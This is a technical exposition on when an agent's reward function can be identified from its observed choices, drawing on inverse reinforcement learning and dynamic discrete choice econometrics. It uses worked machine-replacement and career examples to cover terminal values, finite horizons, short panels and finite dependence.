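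A single state where the agent can stay put is sufficient, since it provides a loop of length one. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist trying to infer what mice want from how they move through a maze with cheese, scents and traps. Kim and colleagues advise designing the maze so that the mouse can stand still.

Their argument doesn't apply to random environments, where the probability of a path depends on chance as well as on the agent's preferences. In their counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, so raising the reward in one state by 10 doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

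### Random transitions and any known terminal reward

Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and to any terminal reward g(s), the amount the agent gets for ending in state s, as long as the observer knows it. The agent makes T decisions and then receives g. Write π_L for its policy at the last decision and v for its value function there. The formula for the family of rewards becomes

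r(s,a) = λ log π_L(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[ g(s′) | s,a ]

Only v is unknown, so two rewards that both fit the last decision can differ only by a function w of the state, an amount the agent gets in s whichever action it takes.

Such an extra amount doesn't affect the last decision, because the agent is already in its state. It can affect earlier decisions, because the agent can steer towards states where w is high. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour throughout only if every plan gives the same expected discounted total of w. The reward is therefore identified up to a constant if only constant functions have this property. Cao and colleagues turn this into two conditions.

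*Full access* at horizon T from a starting state s₀ means that the agent may find itself in any state when it makes its last decision. In symbols, for every state s′,

P( state at decision T is s′ | first state is s₀ ) > 0

under a policy that gives every action some chance.

*Full action-rank* concerns how differently the agent can distribute its time. Let e be the row of numbers with a 1 for s₀ and 0 for every other state, and let P₀, P₁ and so on be the transition matrices of the actions the agent takes in periods 0, 1 and so on. Each plan has a row

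e · ( I + γP₀ + γ²P₀P₁ + γ³P₀P₁P₂ + … )

with T terms in the bracket. The row lists the expected number of visits to each state under the plan, with later visits discounted. The condition is that the rows of all plans together have rank n, the number of states.

Their third theorem states that the reward can be identified only if the environment has full access at horizon T or a later one. Their fourth states that full access and full action-rank at horizon T are enough to identify a time-independent reward from the policy and g, up to a constant. If the environment has full access but lacks full action-rank, the reward remains ambiguous. When transitions are random, this last claim requires counting plans in which the agent's action depends on the state it has reached, because fixed sequences of actions alone could miss some choices that reveal the reward. A footnote in the paper allows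 such plans.

The machine meets both conditions with only two decisions, starting from N. If the operator keeps the new machine, it is equally likely to be new or worn at the second decision, so the environment has full access. The two possible first actions give the rows

keep: (1, 0) + 0.9 · (0.5, 0.5) = (1.45, 0.45)

replace: (1, 0) + 0.9 · (1, 0) = (1.9, 0)

These have rank 2. An extra reward w would be undetectable only if 1.45w(N) + 0.45w(W) = 1.9w(N), which requires w(N) = w(W). A single decision would not be enough, because the only row would then be (1, 0).

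### Reading the reward off the last two decisions

For the operator whose reward for replacing is zero, suppose the observer knows only that g is zero. From the last decision, the observer can infer that the immediate reward for keeping exceeds that for replacing by 1.88 if the machine is new and by 0.58 if it is worn, but not how the rewards in one state compare with those in the other.

For that, the observer needs the second-to-last decision. The log odds of keeping a new machine rise from 1.43 at that decision to 1.88 at the last one. This rise equals 0.45 times the amount by which a new machine is worth more than a worn one at the last decision, so that amount is 1.00. The value of a state at the last decision is the reward for replacing minus the log of the probability of replacing. Minus the log probability is 2.02 for a new machine and 1.03 for a worn one, which accounts for the whole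 difference in value. Replacing must therefore have the same reward in both states. The observer had to assume this when normalising, and can now infer it.

Cao and colleagues point out that with a finite horizon, one long record no longer suffices, because each machine reaches its closing date only once. With records of 1,000 machines, each new when two decisions remain, the standard error of the difference between the two replacement rewards would be about 0.25.

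The assumption of a constant reward can also fail, for instance if the operator loses interest in the job as the closing date approaches. With two decisions starting from N, the observer couldn't detect this, because some constant reward, with its three unknown differences, always fits the three choice probabilities. A third decision adds two more probabilities, which a constant reward may fail to match.

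If the observer doesn't know γ, a third decision also reveals it in principle, but only through a small change in the share of new machines the operator keeps, from 80.0 to 80.7 per cent. In economics, *Identification and semiparametric estimation of a finite horizon dynamic discrete choice model* (Bajari, Chu and colleagues) gives conditions that identify people's time preferences before a deadline when one action ends the decision problem. It also proves that, under certain conditions, the rewards of all actions are identified without normalising any of them. *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023) extends this approach to present-biased people whose reward stays the same over time. For people who foresee their own bias, the method doesn't require data on the final period.

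### Checking larger environments

Listing the rows for every plan soon becomes impractical. With four actions and 15 decisions, 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, fixed sequences of actions produce a row. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) avoid the list by writing one linear equation for each action, state and period that the agent can reach, with the rewards and the values in each period as unknowns. They then check whether the solutions for the reward differ by more than a constant. The computing time of this test grows only polynomially with the number of decisions.

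They applied it to a grid of 25 cells in which a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it where it is. With 15 decisions, the reward was identified from any starting cell. When they removed the chance of staying in the same cell, the reward was no longer identified, because every loop in the grid then has an even length, as on the chessboard described earlier.

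Identifiability can also depend on where the agent starts. In another version of the grid, the agent could leave a strip of cells but never re-enter it. When it started inside the strip, the rewards there remained ambiguous. In a third version, a wall forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to travel up the left edge first, and the rewards along that edge were ambiguous. Shehab and colleagues restored identification in this third grid by assuming that the reward depends only on the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. For three of the four landmark placements they show, this assumption identified even the constant.

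### When the terminal reward is unknown

All of these results for rewards that stay the same over time assume that g is known. The derivation below covers the case where g is unknown. It takes a few lines from the set-up of Cao and colleagues' fourth theorem, but is not part of that theorem.

Take any function φ of the state. Replace the reward and the terminal reward by

r(s,a) + φ(s) − γ · E[ φ(s′) | s,a ]  and  g(s) + φ(s)

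After the last decision, the value of each state is the terminal reward, so it has risen by φ(s). Now suppose that the value function in some period t + 1 has risen by φ. The action values in period t then change by

φ(s) − γ · E[ φ(s′) | s,a ] + γ · E[ φ(s′) | s,a ] = φ(s)

The value of every action in state s rises by the same amount, φ(s), so the choice probabilities in period t do not change. The smoothed maximum of these values, and therefore the value function in period t, also rises by φ(s). By backward induction, the same holds in every period.

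The new reward is still the same in every period and produces the same policy at every decision, including the last. An observer who doesn't know g therefore faces the full ambiguity of potential shaping again, however many decisions the agent makes. Under the conditions of the theorem, this is the only ambiguity, because fixing g identifies the reward up to a constant. Without a known terminal reward, ruling out shaping requires some other restriction, such as a known reward for one action in every state.

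Suppose a dealer will pay 1 more for a new machine than for a worn one when the firm closes, but the observer assumes that both are worth nothing. This amounts to choosing φ(N) = −1 and φ(W) = 0. The observer will infer that the immediate reward for keeping a worn machine is 0.32 lower than for replacing it, when it is 0.58 higher. The wrong reward reproduces the operator's choices exactly in every period, so observing more closing firms with the same dealer would not expose the error.

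How much a deadline helps identify the reward therefore depends on how well the observer knows what the agent expects afterwards. Assuming a zero terminal reward is natural for a game that ends, but harder to defend for a mouse that an experimenter removes from a maze after ten minutes. The mouse may not expect to be removed, and it may still be hungry when that happens.

### Rewards that change from period to period

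The other assumption is just as important. If the reward can differ between periods, the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows g exactly. Cao and colleagues show that every reward of the form

r_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γ · E[ v_{t+1}(s′) | s,a ]

fits the observed policy, where the values after the last decision must equal g but those in all earlier periods are free. That leaves n free numbers for each of the T decisions. For the machine with two decisions and both states observed each time, there are eight rewards, four observed probabilities and four free numbers. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a similar formula for agents that never make mistakes, again with a free value function in each period.

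The last decision still reveals how the rewards for keeping and replacing differ in that period. But the operator may now behave differently one decision earlier because the reward is different, not because of the value of the future, so comparing the two decisions, which made the deadline useful, is no longer informative.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward changes rarely and search for the one with the fewest changes that still explains the policy. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It extends a single constant reward over as many periods as possible, and starts a new one where no constant reward fits any more. It uses the values computed at the start of each stretch as the terminal reward for the stretch before it.

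They prove that this procedure finds the smallest possible number of changes. The proof relies on the fact that the value assumed at the end of a stretch of behaviour does not affect whether a constant reward can explain that stretch. (Their printed argument adjusts the reward only in the last period of the stretch, so the reward would no longer be constant. Shaping the reward in every period, as in the derivation above, gives the result they need.) They also propose assuming instead that the rewards in all periods are weighted sums of the same few unknown features. Finding the smallest number of features is harder, and they solve it approximately.

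## Data that end before the agent's horizon

A deadline helps the observer only if the data include it, and many datasets end long before. Suppose people start their careers at 20 and retire at 65, and a survey follows them for the first five years. Each year they either work or stay at home, and each year of work adds experience, which makes later work more rewarding. A 24-year-old who takes a badly paid job may enjoy the job or may want the experience. The value of that experience depends on the next 40 years, which the survey doesn't cover.

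Records that start late don't cause this problem. If the survey had begun at age 22, the observer would only need to know how much experience each person already had, because the current state contains everything from the past that still matters.

The machine's operator also plans beyond the end of the records, but this has not been a problem so far because neither the policy nor the environment changed. A few months of records showed what every later month would look like. But workers age, recessions come and go, and products become obsolete. Arcidiacono and Miller observe that most applied studies nevertheless assume an unchanging problem or impose other strong restrictions. Studies of firms rely especially heavily on the assumption that the problem doesn't change, because their models let firms operate forever and no data set can cover that long.

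### Known terms and an unseen value

For rewards that may change from period to period, Arcidiacono and Miller separate what the records determine from what they leave open. Let T be the last observed period, and let J be a reference action whose reward is zero in every state and period. Write ψ_t(s) = −log π_t(J|s) for the cost of committing to J, with λ = 1. The reward of action a in an observed period t is then

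r_t(s,a) = log( π_t(a|s) / π_t(J|s) ) + K_t(s,a) + γ^{T+1−t} · ( E_J[ V_{T+1} ] − E_a[ V_{T+1} ] )

Here E_a is the average over the states that the agent would reach by taking a now and J in every later period, and E_J is the same average when the agent starts with J. The middle term collects the commitment costs in the observed periods after t:

K_t(s,a) = γ( E_J[ψ_{t+1}] − E_a[ψ_{t+1}] ) + … + γ^{T−t}( E_J[ψ_T] − E_a[ψ_T] )

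The earlier formula for a stationary environment sums the same costs over an infinite horizon. The observer can compute the first two terms from choice frequencies and transitions. The last term contains the value of each state in the first period after the records end, which the observed choices do not identify separately.

(The 2013 draft prints the exponent in the last term as T − t. In the last observed period this would leave next period's value undiscounted, whereas the draft's own definition of the action value discounts it once. The exponent must therefore be T + 1 − t.)

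In the survey, staying at home can serve as the reference action. A person with x years of experience who works this year and then stays at home has x + 1 years when the survey ends, compared with x if they also stay at home this year. The unseen term is therefore −γ^{T+1−t} · [ V_{T+1}(x+1) − V_{T+1}(x) ], which is minus the discounted value of one more year of experience.

Arcidiacono and Miller's fourth theorem gives an upper bound on the number of dimensions of the reward function that remain undetermined. If the observer knows γ, the distribution of the hidden tastes and the reward of the reference action, that number is at most the number of states the agent can reach in period T + 1, minus one. This is because knowing the values in those states would determine every reward. The bound is one less than the number of states because adding the same number to all the values does not change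 the rewards.

People who start with no experience can have from zero to five years of it by the end of the five-year survey, which gives six possible states. The survey involves 15 rewards for working: one in the first year, two in the second and so on up to five in the last. Those rewards depend on five unknown numbers, the values of each year of experience from the first to the fifth. A ten-year survey would have 55 rewards and ten unknown numbers. That is fewer unknown numbers per reward, but each of the 55 rewards still depends on one of them.

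Magnac and Thesmar's two-period result relied on an assumed future value. In a longer problem, assuming that value means assuming something about all the agent's later rewards, transitions and choices.

A wrong normalisation distorts the estimated rewards even when the data cover entire careers. Miller (2023), in *Identification*, calls it misleading to interpret the rewards of other actions as relative to the reward of the reference action. Suppose older people who stay at home receive a pension that grows with their work experience. If the observer sets the reward of staying at home to zero at every age, the estimated reward of working at 24 will include the discounted value of the resulting increase in the pension.

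### Setting the unseen value to zero

The simplest way to deal with the last term is to drop it. The observer then analyses the data as if the agent's problem ended with the records. In the last observed period, the true relationship between choices and rewards is

log( π_T(a|s) / π_T(b|s) ) = r_T(s,a) − r_T(s,b) + γ · ( E[ V_{T+1} | s,a ] − E[ V_{T+1} | s,b ] )

An observer who assumes that V_{T+1} is zero takes the whole left-hand side for a difference in reward. Hence

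estimated difference = true difference + γ · ( E[ V_{T+1} | s,a ] − E[ V_{T+1} | s,b ] )

Suppose that 75 per cent of 24-year-olds with a given amount of experience work. The log odds are 1.10, so an observer who ignores the future concludes that working is 1.10 more rewarding than staying at home. Now suppose that almost everyone works from 25 to 64, and that each year of experience adds 0.1 to the reward of every later year. With γ = 0.95, an extra year of experience is worth 1.74 at age 25, or 1.66 after discounting it to age 24. The observer's estimate is therefore 1.66 too high, and the true reward of working at 24 is 0.56 lower than that of staying at home. For people of 59, who have only five more years to work, the error is 0.43.

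The error vanishes if γ is zero or if the two actions have the same expected terminal value. The expected terminal values are equal if, for example, both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, or the unseen value is the same in every state the agent could reach. Assuming a value of 50 in every state would give the same estimates as assuming zero, because the error comes from treating the states as equally valuable.

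Sometimes the error changes only the constant term in the estimated reward. In the example, an extra year of experience is worth 1.74 whether the person already has none or four years. The observer therefore overstates the reward of working by 1.66 at every level of experience, but still correctly estimates how much experience adds to the current reward.

This fortunate case depends on the terminal value rising linearly with experience. If a first year of experience is worth 1.74 at age 25 but a fifth year only half as much, the observer overstates the reward of working by 1.66 for beginners and by 0.83 for people with four years of experience. The estimated effect of those four years on the reward of working is then 0.83 too low, which can make a positive effect look negative.

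### The machine when the records stop

For the operator whose reward for replacing is zero in both states, a new machine is worth D = 1.10 more than a worn one. The operator expects to continue indefinitely, but the observer has records only up to a certain month and assumes all machines are worthless afterwards. The observer therefore takes the observed log odds of keeping a machine in the last recorded month as the estimated rewards for keeping it.

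| | True reward | Estimate with a terminal value of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Keep minus replace in N | 1.88 | 1.39 |
| Keep minus replace in W | 0.58 | −0.41 |
| Effect of wear (first row minus second) | 1.30 | 1.79 |

Compared with replacing it, keeping a new machine lowers the operator's expected later value by 0.45D = 0.49, and keeping a worn one lowers it by 0.9D = 0.99. The observer mistakes both reductions for lower immediate rewards. Because the reduction is larger for a worn machine, the estimated reward for keeping one has the wrong sign, and the estimated effect of wear is 38 per cent too high. The estimates still fit the last month's choices perfectly.

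The mistake grows if the observer then uses these rewards to predict behaviour over a long horizon. The estimates already include the operator's concern for the future, and a model with γ = 0.9 counts it again. The model predicts that the operator will keep 72 per cent of new machines and 21 per cent of worn ones, but the actual shares are 80 and 40 per cent.

If the observer lets the rewards vary from month to month, the estimates are correct for every month except the last, because replacing resets the machine and the unseen value drops out of the formula for those earlier months. The estimated reward for keeping a worn machine stays at 0.58 until the last month, when it falls to −0.41. This drop could be mistaken for a sudden change in the operator's preferences. When another month of records arrives, the estimate for the former last month returns to 0.58 and the drop moves to the new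 last month.

Arcidiacono and Miller call this kind of dependence the "crippling limitation" of setting the terminal values to zero. The estimates can be interpreted only relative to an assumption about the final period, and the meaning of that assumption changes with the length of the data.

### How far back the error reaches

In earlier periods, the formula multiplies the unseen difference in value by γ^{T+1−t}, so discounting alone makes the error shrink. How fast it shrinks also depends on how long the effects of a choice last. The table shows the weight of the unseen difference in the estimated reward. This difference is between the values of a new and a worn machine for the choice in state W, and between the values of x + 1 and x years of experience for the worker.

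| | Last observed period | One period earlier | Two earlier | Five earlier | Ten earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, replacing has zero reward | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine, keeping has zero reward | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Worker, γ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The second row compares replacing a worn machine now with keeping it, where the machine is kept every month afterward in both cases. The replacement has an even chance of wearing out each month, so its advantage halves monthly, and discounting reduces it by another tenth. In the experience example, experience never depreciates, so only discounting reduces the error. The weight is still 0.77 in the first year of the five-year survey, and it would fall below 0.1 only if the records ran for about 45 years.

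When the data cover many periods, Chou, Ridder and Shi (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, recommend relying more on the early ones, where the value of what happens after the data end hardly matters. A short survey of a long career has no such periods. Chou and colleagues also point out that the rewards in the last observed period cannot be identified without further assumptions, because no data separate them from the value of whatever follows.

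### Simulating the missing years

The observer can try to reconstruct the future instead of leaving it out. *Conditional Choice Probability Estimators* (Miller, 2023) describes a method that Miller published with Hotz, Sanders and Smith in 1994. For each observed decision and each possible action, a computer draws a path of later states and choices from the estimated transitions and policy. It adds up the discounted rewards along the path, including the agent's average hidden taste for each chosen action. The observer then finds the rewards that make the differences between these totals best match the observed log odds.

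The method avoids solving the agent's decision problem, but constructing a lifetime path requires a policy and transition probabilities for every year. The observer can use the machine's frequencies from the last month of data for all later months, but needs to know how the 24-year-olds will choose at 50.

Today's 50-year-olds are one source of such information. By joining the records of people of different ages, the observer can build what economists call a synthetic cohort, an artificial group whose records cover every age even though the survey is short. This works if the young will face the same rewards and opportunities in 26 years as the 50-year-olds do now, and if they expect to. A recession during the survey would be enough to violate these conditions, and averaging over more people would not remove its effect because it affects everyone in the survey at once.

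Another approach is to assume that the reward is the same function of the state in every period and to solve the agent's problem through to retirement. The terminal value then follows from the model. According to Arcidiacono and Miller, all methods that solve the full problem extend the form of the reward beyond the data in this way, and almost all models of working lives assume far more than they need to determine the rewards. Researchers can use the extra assumptions to test whether the reward was stable during the survey, but they cannot separately test the years afterwards, when health and family life may change what work is worth.

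Chou and colleagues describe the choice of where to end a simulation as a dilemma. Stopping where the data stop leaves out a future that may matter a great deal, but continuing requires assumptions about how states and rewards will evolve. There is no agreed way to make those assumptions or to know how large the resulting error is.

Assuming future effects that don't exist can distort reward estimates as much as ignoring real ones. Suppose the firm has told the operator that it will replace every machine with a new model next month, whatever its condition. New and worn machines are then equally valuable after this month, and the operator keeps 87 per cent of new machines and 64 per cent of worn ones. An observer who has records only of this month, and assumes that the month is typical, would wrongly add a future advantage for new machines. The observer would estimate the reward for keeping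 a worn machine as 1.48 instead of 0.58, and the effect of wear as 0.85 instead of 1.30. Assuming a terminal value of zero would have given the correct estimates in this case.

Chou and colleagues tested the simulation method on artificial data about car dealers who decide each year whether to offer electric vehicles. A dealer's state consists of two measures of readiness, such as charging equipment and staff training. The dealers' problem ended after three years, but in one set of tests the analyst did not know this and simulated up to year 50, assuming that transitions after year three matched those just before it.

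In the first of two designs, this moved the estimated average advantage of offering electric vehicles in year two from −0.51 to −0.34. The true value was −0.5. In year three, the two measures of readiness truly raised the reward of *not* offering them by 0.5 and 0.4 per unit. The estimates were 0.27 and 0.32 when the analyst knew the true horizon, and −0.04 and 0.01 when the analyst simulated to year 50. In the second design, the year-two estimate stayed close to the true value. Chou and colleagues warn against reading much into the year-three estimates, because the data do not identify them without extra assumptions. The program's output does not indicate this problem.

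Assumptions about the future are easier to defend when they concern only a small part of it. If some action cancels the effects of earlier choices within the observed periods, as replacing the machine does, the observer may not need the terminal value. If the reward is stable over the observed periods, the observer can try to estimate it and the terminal value together. An excluded variable can also help. The observer inferred D = 1.10 directly from the operator's response to hard jobs, and could do so even in the last month of the records.

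### Forecasts from a short panel

Some forecasts do not depend on the unseen value. In the published version of their paper (2020), Arcidiacono and Miller show that the observer can predict the agent's response to a temporary change in rewards, even though the rewards remain unidentified.

To see why, suppose that the firm pays the operator a premium of 1 for each replacement during a single observed month. The premium doesn't change the value of each state after that month, whatever it is, so the log odds of keeping a machine fall by 1. The operator keeps 60 per cent of new machines that month instead of 80, and 20 per cent of worn ones instead of 40.

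If the firm announces the premium in advance, the operator's behaviour changes in earlier months too. The value of being in state s in the premium month rises by

log Σ π(a|s) exp( ξ(a) )

where ξ(a) is the amount added to the reward of action a. This is a function of the observed policy alone. For the premium of 1, the rise is 0.30 with a new machine and 0.71 with a worn one, because the owner of a worn machine is more likely to collect. In the month before, the operator therefore waits, keeping 49 per cent of worn machines instead of 40 and 83 per cent of new ones instead of 80. Every reward in the operator's family gives these same numbers, and D appears nowhere in the calculation.

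Unlike a temporary premium, a permanent one also raises the values after the records end, by amounts that depend on how often the operator will replace machines in those months. If the policy is stable, the observer can infer this frequency from the records, which is why the earlier forecast for a permanent premium was the same under every normalisation. For the young workers, a permanent wage subsidy would change the value of experience by an amount that depends on how much they will work in middle age, which the survey does not cover.

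The effects of changes in the transitions are harder to predict, even if the changes last only one period. Suppose that during the last observed month every new machine wears out with probability 0.8, as it would on a hard job. The operator would keep 80 per cent of new machines if D = 0, 75 per cent if D = 1.10 and 70 per cent if D = 2. All three values of D fit the records of that month. An engineer who is sure that D lies between 0 and 2 can still conclude that the operator would keep between 70 and 80 per cent of new machines.

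Arcidiacono and Miller state that the observer usually cannot use a short panel to predict how the agent would respond to changed transitions. Their exception requires that the agent can cancel the effects of different current choices by taking a single action in the following periods, and that the observer knows that action's reward.

The artificial car dealers show the same contrast between the two kinds of forecast. In one test, a rebate worth 0.5 was suspended for the first year only. In the other, for one year, offering electric vehicles added less to a dealer's readiness. The table gives the percentage change in the average probability of offering electric vehicles in year one, when the analyst simulated to year 50.

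| | True change | Forecast with flexibly estimated transitions | Forecast with linear transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design: rebate ends | −21.7 | −23.0 | −24.5 |
| First design: readiness grows less | −19.0 | −15.6 | −16.1 |
| Second design: rebate ends | −24.5 | −26.2 | −27.4 |
| Second design: readiness grows less | −39.2 | −35.9 | +1.4 |

All the forecasts for the rebate are within three percentage points of the truth, however badly the analyst modelled the later years. Forecasts for the change in readiness varied five to thirteen times as much between simulated data sets as those for the rebate. In the second design, readiness followed a curved path, and the analyst who assumed a linear one predicted almost no response to a change that cut the true probability by 39 per cent.

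Researchers often make forecasts of the second kind, for example about what firms would do if demand became more volatile. Kalouptsidi and colleagues report in an earlier version of their paper that most published forecasts of this kind are identified, but only because the researchers who made them assumed that the reward has a particular form with a few unknown parameters, so the forecasts are only as reliable as that assumption.

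## Actions that cancel the unseen future

In the last section, the observer recovered the right reward for every recorded month except the last, because replacing a machine removes the effect of its past wear. To interpret this month's choice, the observer needs to know how much more a new machine will be worth next month than a worn one. If the operator replaced the machine next month in either case, everything after that would be the same, so the comparison doesn't depend on the unseen years.

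### Starting afresh or leaving for good

As before, the value of a state is the value of committing to an action plus the commitment cost. For replacing the machine in period t + 1, with λ = 1, this gives

V_{t+1}(N) = r(N,replace) + γV_{t+2}(N) − log π_{t+1}(replace|N)

V_{t+1}(W) = r(W,replace) + γV_{t+2}(N) − log π_{t+1}(replace|W)

Both lines contain the same V_{t+2}(N), because a replaced machine is always new one period later. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

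D = r(N,replace) − r(W,replace) + log( π_{t+1}(replace|W) / π_{t+1}(replace|N) )

If replacing has the same reward in both states, then D = log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, or about 1.10. The operator replaces worn machines three times as often as new ones, and this ratio is enough to calculate how much more a new machine is worth. The earlier calculation gave the same number, but it added up commitment costs over an infinite future, so it required the problem to stay the same forever.

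In the earlier example of the firm with a closing date, suppose an observer has records of the last two decisions but doesn't know about the closing date. The observer can still infer D = 1.00 from the replacement rates at the last decision, and then correctly calculate that the reward for keeping a worn machine at the decision before it is 0.58.

With 1,000 periods of records from the original operator, the standard error of D is about 0.09. It would be much larger if the operator rarely replaced new machines. At a replacement rate of 1 per cent, 600 decisions about new machines would include about six replacements, and the log of that rate alone would have a standard error of 0.4.

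Replacing the machine is a renewal action, and Rust's engine replacement is the standard example. A terminating action ends the decision problem. *Nonstationary dynamic models with finite dependence* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2019) gives two examples, a firm's exit from its industry and sterilisation. Hotz and Miller (1993) used sterilisation in a model of couples deciding whether to have children. Many problems have no such action. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) describes women who choose each period whether to work and whether to accept welfare benefits. Past work raises later wages, and the women can always choose to work later, so no choice closes off the future.

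After a terminating action, no later value remains at all. If leaving the market has zero reward, the value of being open next year is simply −log π_{t+1}(exit|s). A firm that would leave with probability 0.1 values being open at 2.30, and one that would leave with probability 0.3 values it at 1.20. The reward of any other action a is therefore

r_t(s,a) = log( π_t(a|s) / π_t(exit|s) ) + γ · E[ log π_{t+1}(exit|s′) | s,a ]

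Suppose 90 per cent of firms in some state stay open this year, and next year they are equally likely to be in a state with an exit rate of 0.1 or one with an exit rate of 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the reward for staying open this year is 2.20 − 0.9 × 1.75 = 0.62.

Daljord, Nekipelov and Park (2019) use this formula to find γ as well. If an action has the same reward in two periods, any difference in its log odds must come from a difference in next period's value, and dividing the first difference by the second gives γ. Three consecutive periods of data are enough, even if they end long before the agent's horizon. For the machine with a closing date, the log odds of keeping a worn machine rise by 0.092 between the third-to-last and second-to-last decisions, while next period's D falls by 0.102. The ratio of their sizes gives a γ of 0.9.

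### Two routes to the same state

Renewal and terminating actions are special cases of finite dependence. Two current choices i and j have this property if the observer can follow each of them with later choices so that, after a few periods, every state is equally likely on both routes. Write κ(s|i) for the weight on state s after choice i and the choices that follow it. Arcidiacono and Miller define ρ-period dependence by the condition

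κ_{t+ρ+1}(s|i) = κ_{t+ρ+1}(s|j) for every state s

For renewal and terminating actions, ρ = 1. The definition applies to a pair of choices in a particular state, so some pairs in an environment may satisfy it while others do not.

The agent need not ever follow these routes. The value of a state equals the value of committing to *any* action plus that action's commitment cost, so it also equals every weighted average of these sums:

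V(s) = Σ ω(a|s) · [ Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) ]

The weights ω(a|s) only need to sum to one in each state. They can be negative or greater than one, because the equation is an identity and does not describe how an agent behaves.

The machine offers many routes. Suppose it is worn, and let ω_N and ω_W be the weights on replacing a new or a worn machine next period. If the operator keeps the machine now, the weight on a new machine two periods from now is ω_W. If the operator replaces it now, that weight is 0.5 + 0.5ω_N. The two are equal when

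ω_W − 0.5ω_N = 0.5

Replacing the machine in both states solves this equation, with both weights equal to one. So does keeping a new machine and replacing a worn one half the time. A third solution never replaces a worn machine, but puts a weight of −1 on replacing a new one and 2 on keeping it. An observer who knows the rewards along the route gets D = 1.10 from all three solutions, but each requires knowing a different set of rewards.

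For one-period dependence, finding the weights means solving linear equations like this one, with one equation for each state the agent could reach in two periods, minus one. Put the coefficients of the weights in a matrix H and the constants in a column K. Suitable weights exist exactly when

rank H = rank [ H K ]

For the worn machine, H is the row (1, −0.5) and K is 0.5, so both ranks are 1 and the test succeeds. If no dealer had machines for sale next month, the operator would have no choice to make then. H would contain only zeros, the ranks would be 0 and 1, and the effect of today's choice would last beyond next month.

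The size of H depends on how many states the agent can reach within the next few periods, which may be far fewer than the total. When ρ is greater than one, the equations multiply weights from different periods together, so they are nonlinear. Arcidiacono and Miller split the problem by which states have nonzero weight, and show that the search takes a finite number of steps. Before this result, researchers had to guess a sequence of actions and check that it worked, which is why almost all applications relied on a terminating or renewal action.

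Competition between firms makes routes harder to find. Rivals respond next year to what a firm does this year, so the firm usually cannot restore the same market in one step. Arcidiacono and Miller look for choices that first make the rivals' states match and then the firm's own.

### Why negative weights help

Arcidiacono and Miller illustrate the weights with a job seeker, who each period either stays at home or applies for a temporary job. An application in period t succeeds with probability q_t. A job lasts one period and adds a year of experience. Experience is never lost, so no action resets the state.

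Two routes lead to the same distribution of experience. The first is to apply now and stay at home next period, which adds a year of experience with probability q_t. The second is to stay at home now and apply next period with weight q_t/q_{t+1}, which adds a year with total weight (q_t/q_{t+1}) · q_{t+1} = q_t.

Suppose jobs are becoming scarcer, with q_t = 0.6 and q_{t+1} = 0.4. Someone who stays at home now can gain experience next period with a probability of at most 0.4, so no plan they could actually follow matches the 0.6 probability from applying now. The calculation matches it by putting a weight of 1.5 on applying next period and −0.5 on staying at home again, since 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If weights had to lie between zero and one, these two routes could not be matched whenever the job market was getting worse.

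The rank test also gives a less obvious solution, in which a person who stays at home now does so again next period. A person who applies now stays at home next period if the application succeeds. If it fails, the weight on applying next period is −q_t/[(1 − q_t)q_{t+1}], or −3.75 here. This contributes 0.4 × (−3.75) × 0.4 = −0.6 to the weight on having an extra year of experience, which cancels the 0.6 from applying now.

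### What the observer must know about the route

Finite dependence removes the value of the distant future but leaves the rewards along the route. For the young workers in the five-year survey, a job is always available, so working now and staying at home next year leads to the same experience as doing the reverse. Suppose that staying at home always has zero reward, that 75 per cent of people with x years of experience work both this year and next, and that 80 per cent of those with x + 1 years work next year. With γ = 0.95, the two routes give

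r_t(x,work) − 0.95 · r_{t+1}(x,work) = −0.16

The reward for working this year is −0.16 if next year's is zero, and 0.79 if next year's is 1. Next year's reward depends on the one after that, and so on until the survey ends. The data determine how these rewards are related, but the numbers at the end of the survey remain unknown.

To keep the unseen future value out of the earlier rewards, the observer has to choose a normalisation that makes the rewards along the two routes cancel. In their 2013 draft, Arcidiacono and Miller prove that such a normalisation always exists. If the routes take ρ periods to meet, the normalisation has to cover the last ρ periods of the data. In earlier periods, the observer may fix the reward of any action. Choices in the last ρ periods help to identify earlier rewards but not the rewards of their own periods, because those remain mixed with the unseen value.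 A three-year survey with two-period dependence therefore identifies rewards only for the first year.

In the machine example, the observer must know how the reward for replacing differs between new and worn machines in the last recorded month. A dealer's price list for that month would be enough. It gives the right D for that month, which in turn gives the difference between the rewards for keeping and replacing in the month before. For earlier months, the observer could instead use a log of running costs to infer the replacement rewards.

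The job seeker's normalisation is much harder to defend. The condition in the 2013 draft assumes that, next period, working with x years of experience is exactly as rewarding as staying at home with x + 1 years. This is implausible for real jobs, but, as with other normalisations, no data could contradict it. Arcidiacono and Miller accept that the required normalisation is sometimes unnatural and recommend other restrictions on the reward.

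An action's reward can depend on the current state even if the action erases that state's effect on the future, as in the earlier examples of trade-in prices and land sales. The assumption is most believable when the agent gives up the old asset for nothing, or when the observer has a record of its sale price.

Terminating actions need particular care because their reward includes the value of everything that happens afterwards. An observer who assumes this reward is therefore also making an assumption about the unseen future. For example, setting the reward of sterilisation to zero in every state assumes that the rest of life is equally good for a couple with no children and a couple with three.

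If the normalisation is right, it also helps with forecasts. In the last section's example of a month of faster wear, the forecast share of new machines kept could be anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent. For any recorded month except the last, the following month's replacement rates narrow this to 75 per cent. This is the exception that Arcidiacono and Miller allow for forecasts under changed transitions.

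### Learning the reward of leaving

In some problems the data can reveal the terminating action's reward. The theorem by Bajari and colleagues that needs no normalisation concerns mortgage borrowers who can pay, prepay or default. Default is the terminating action.

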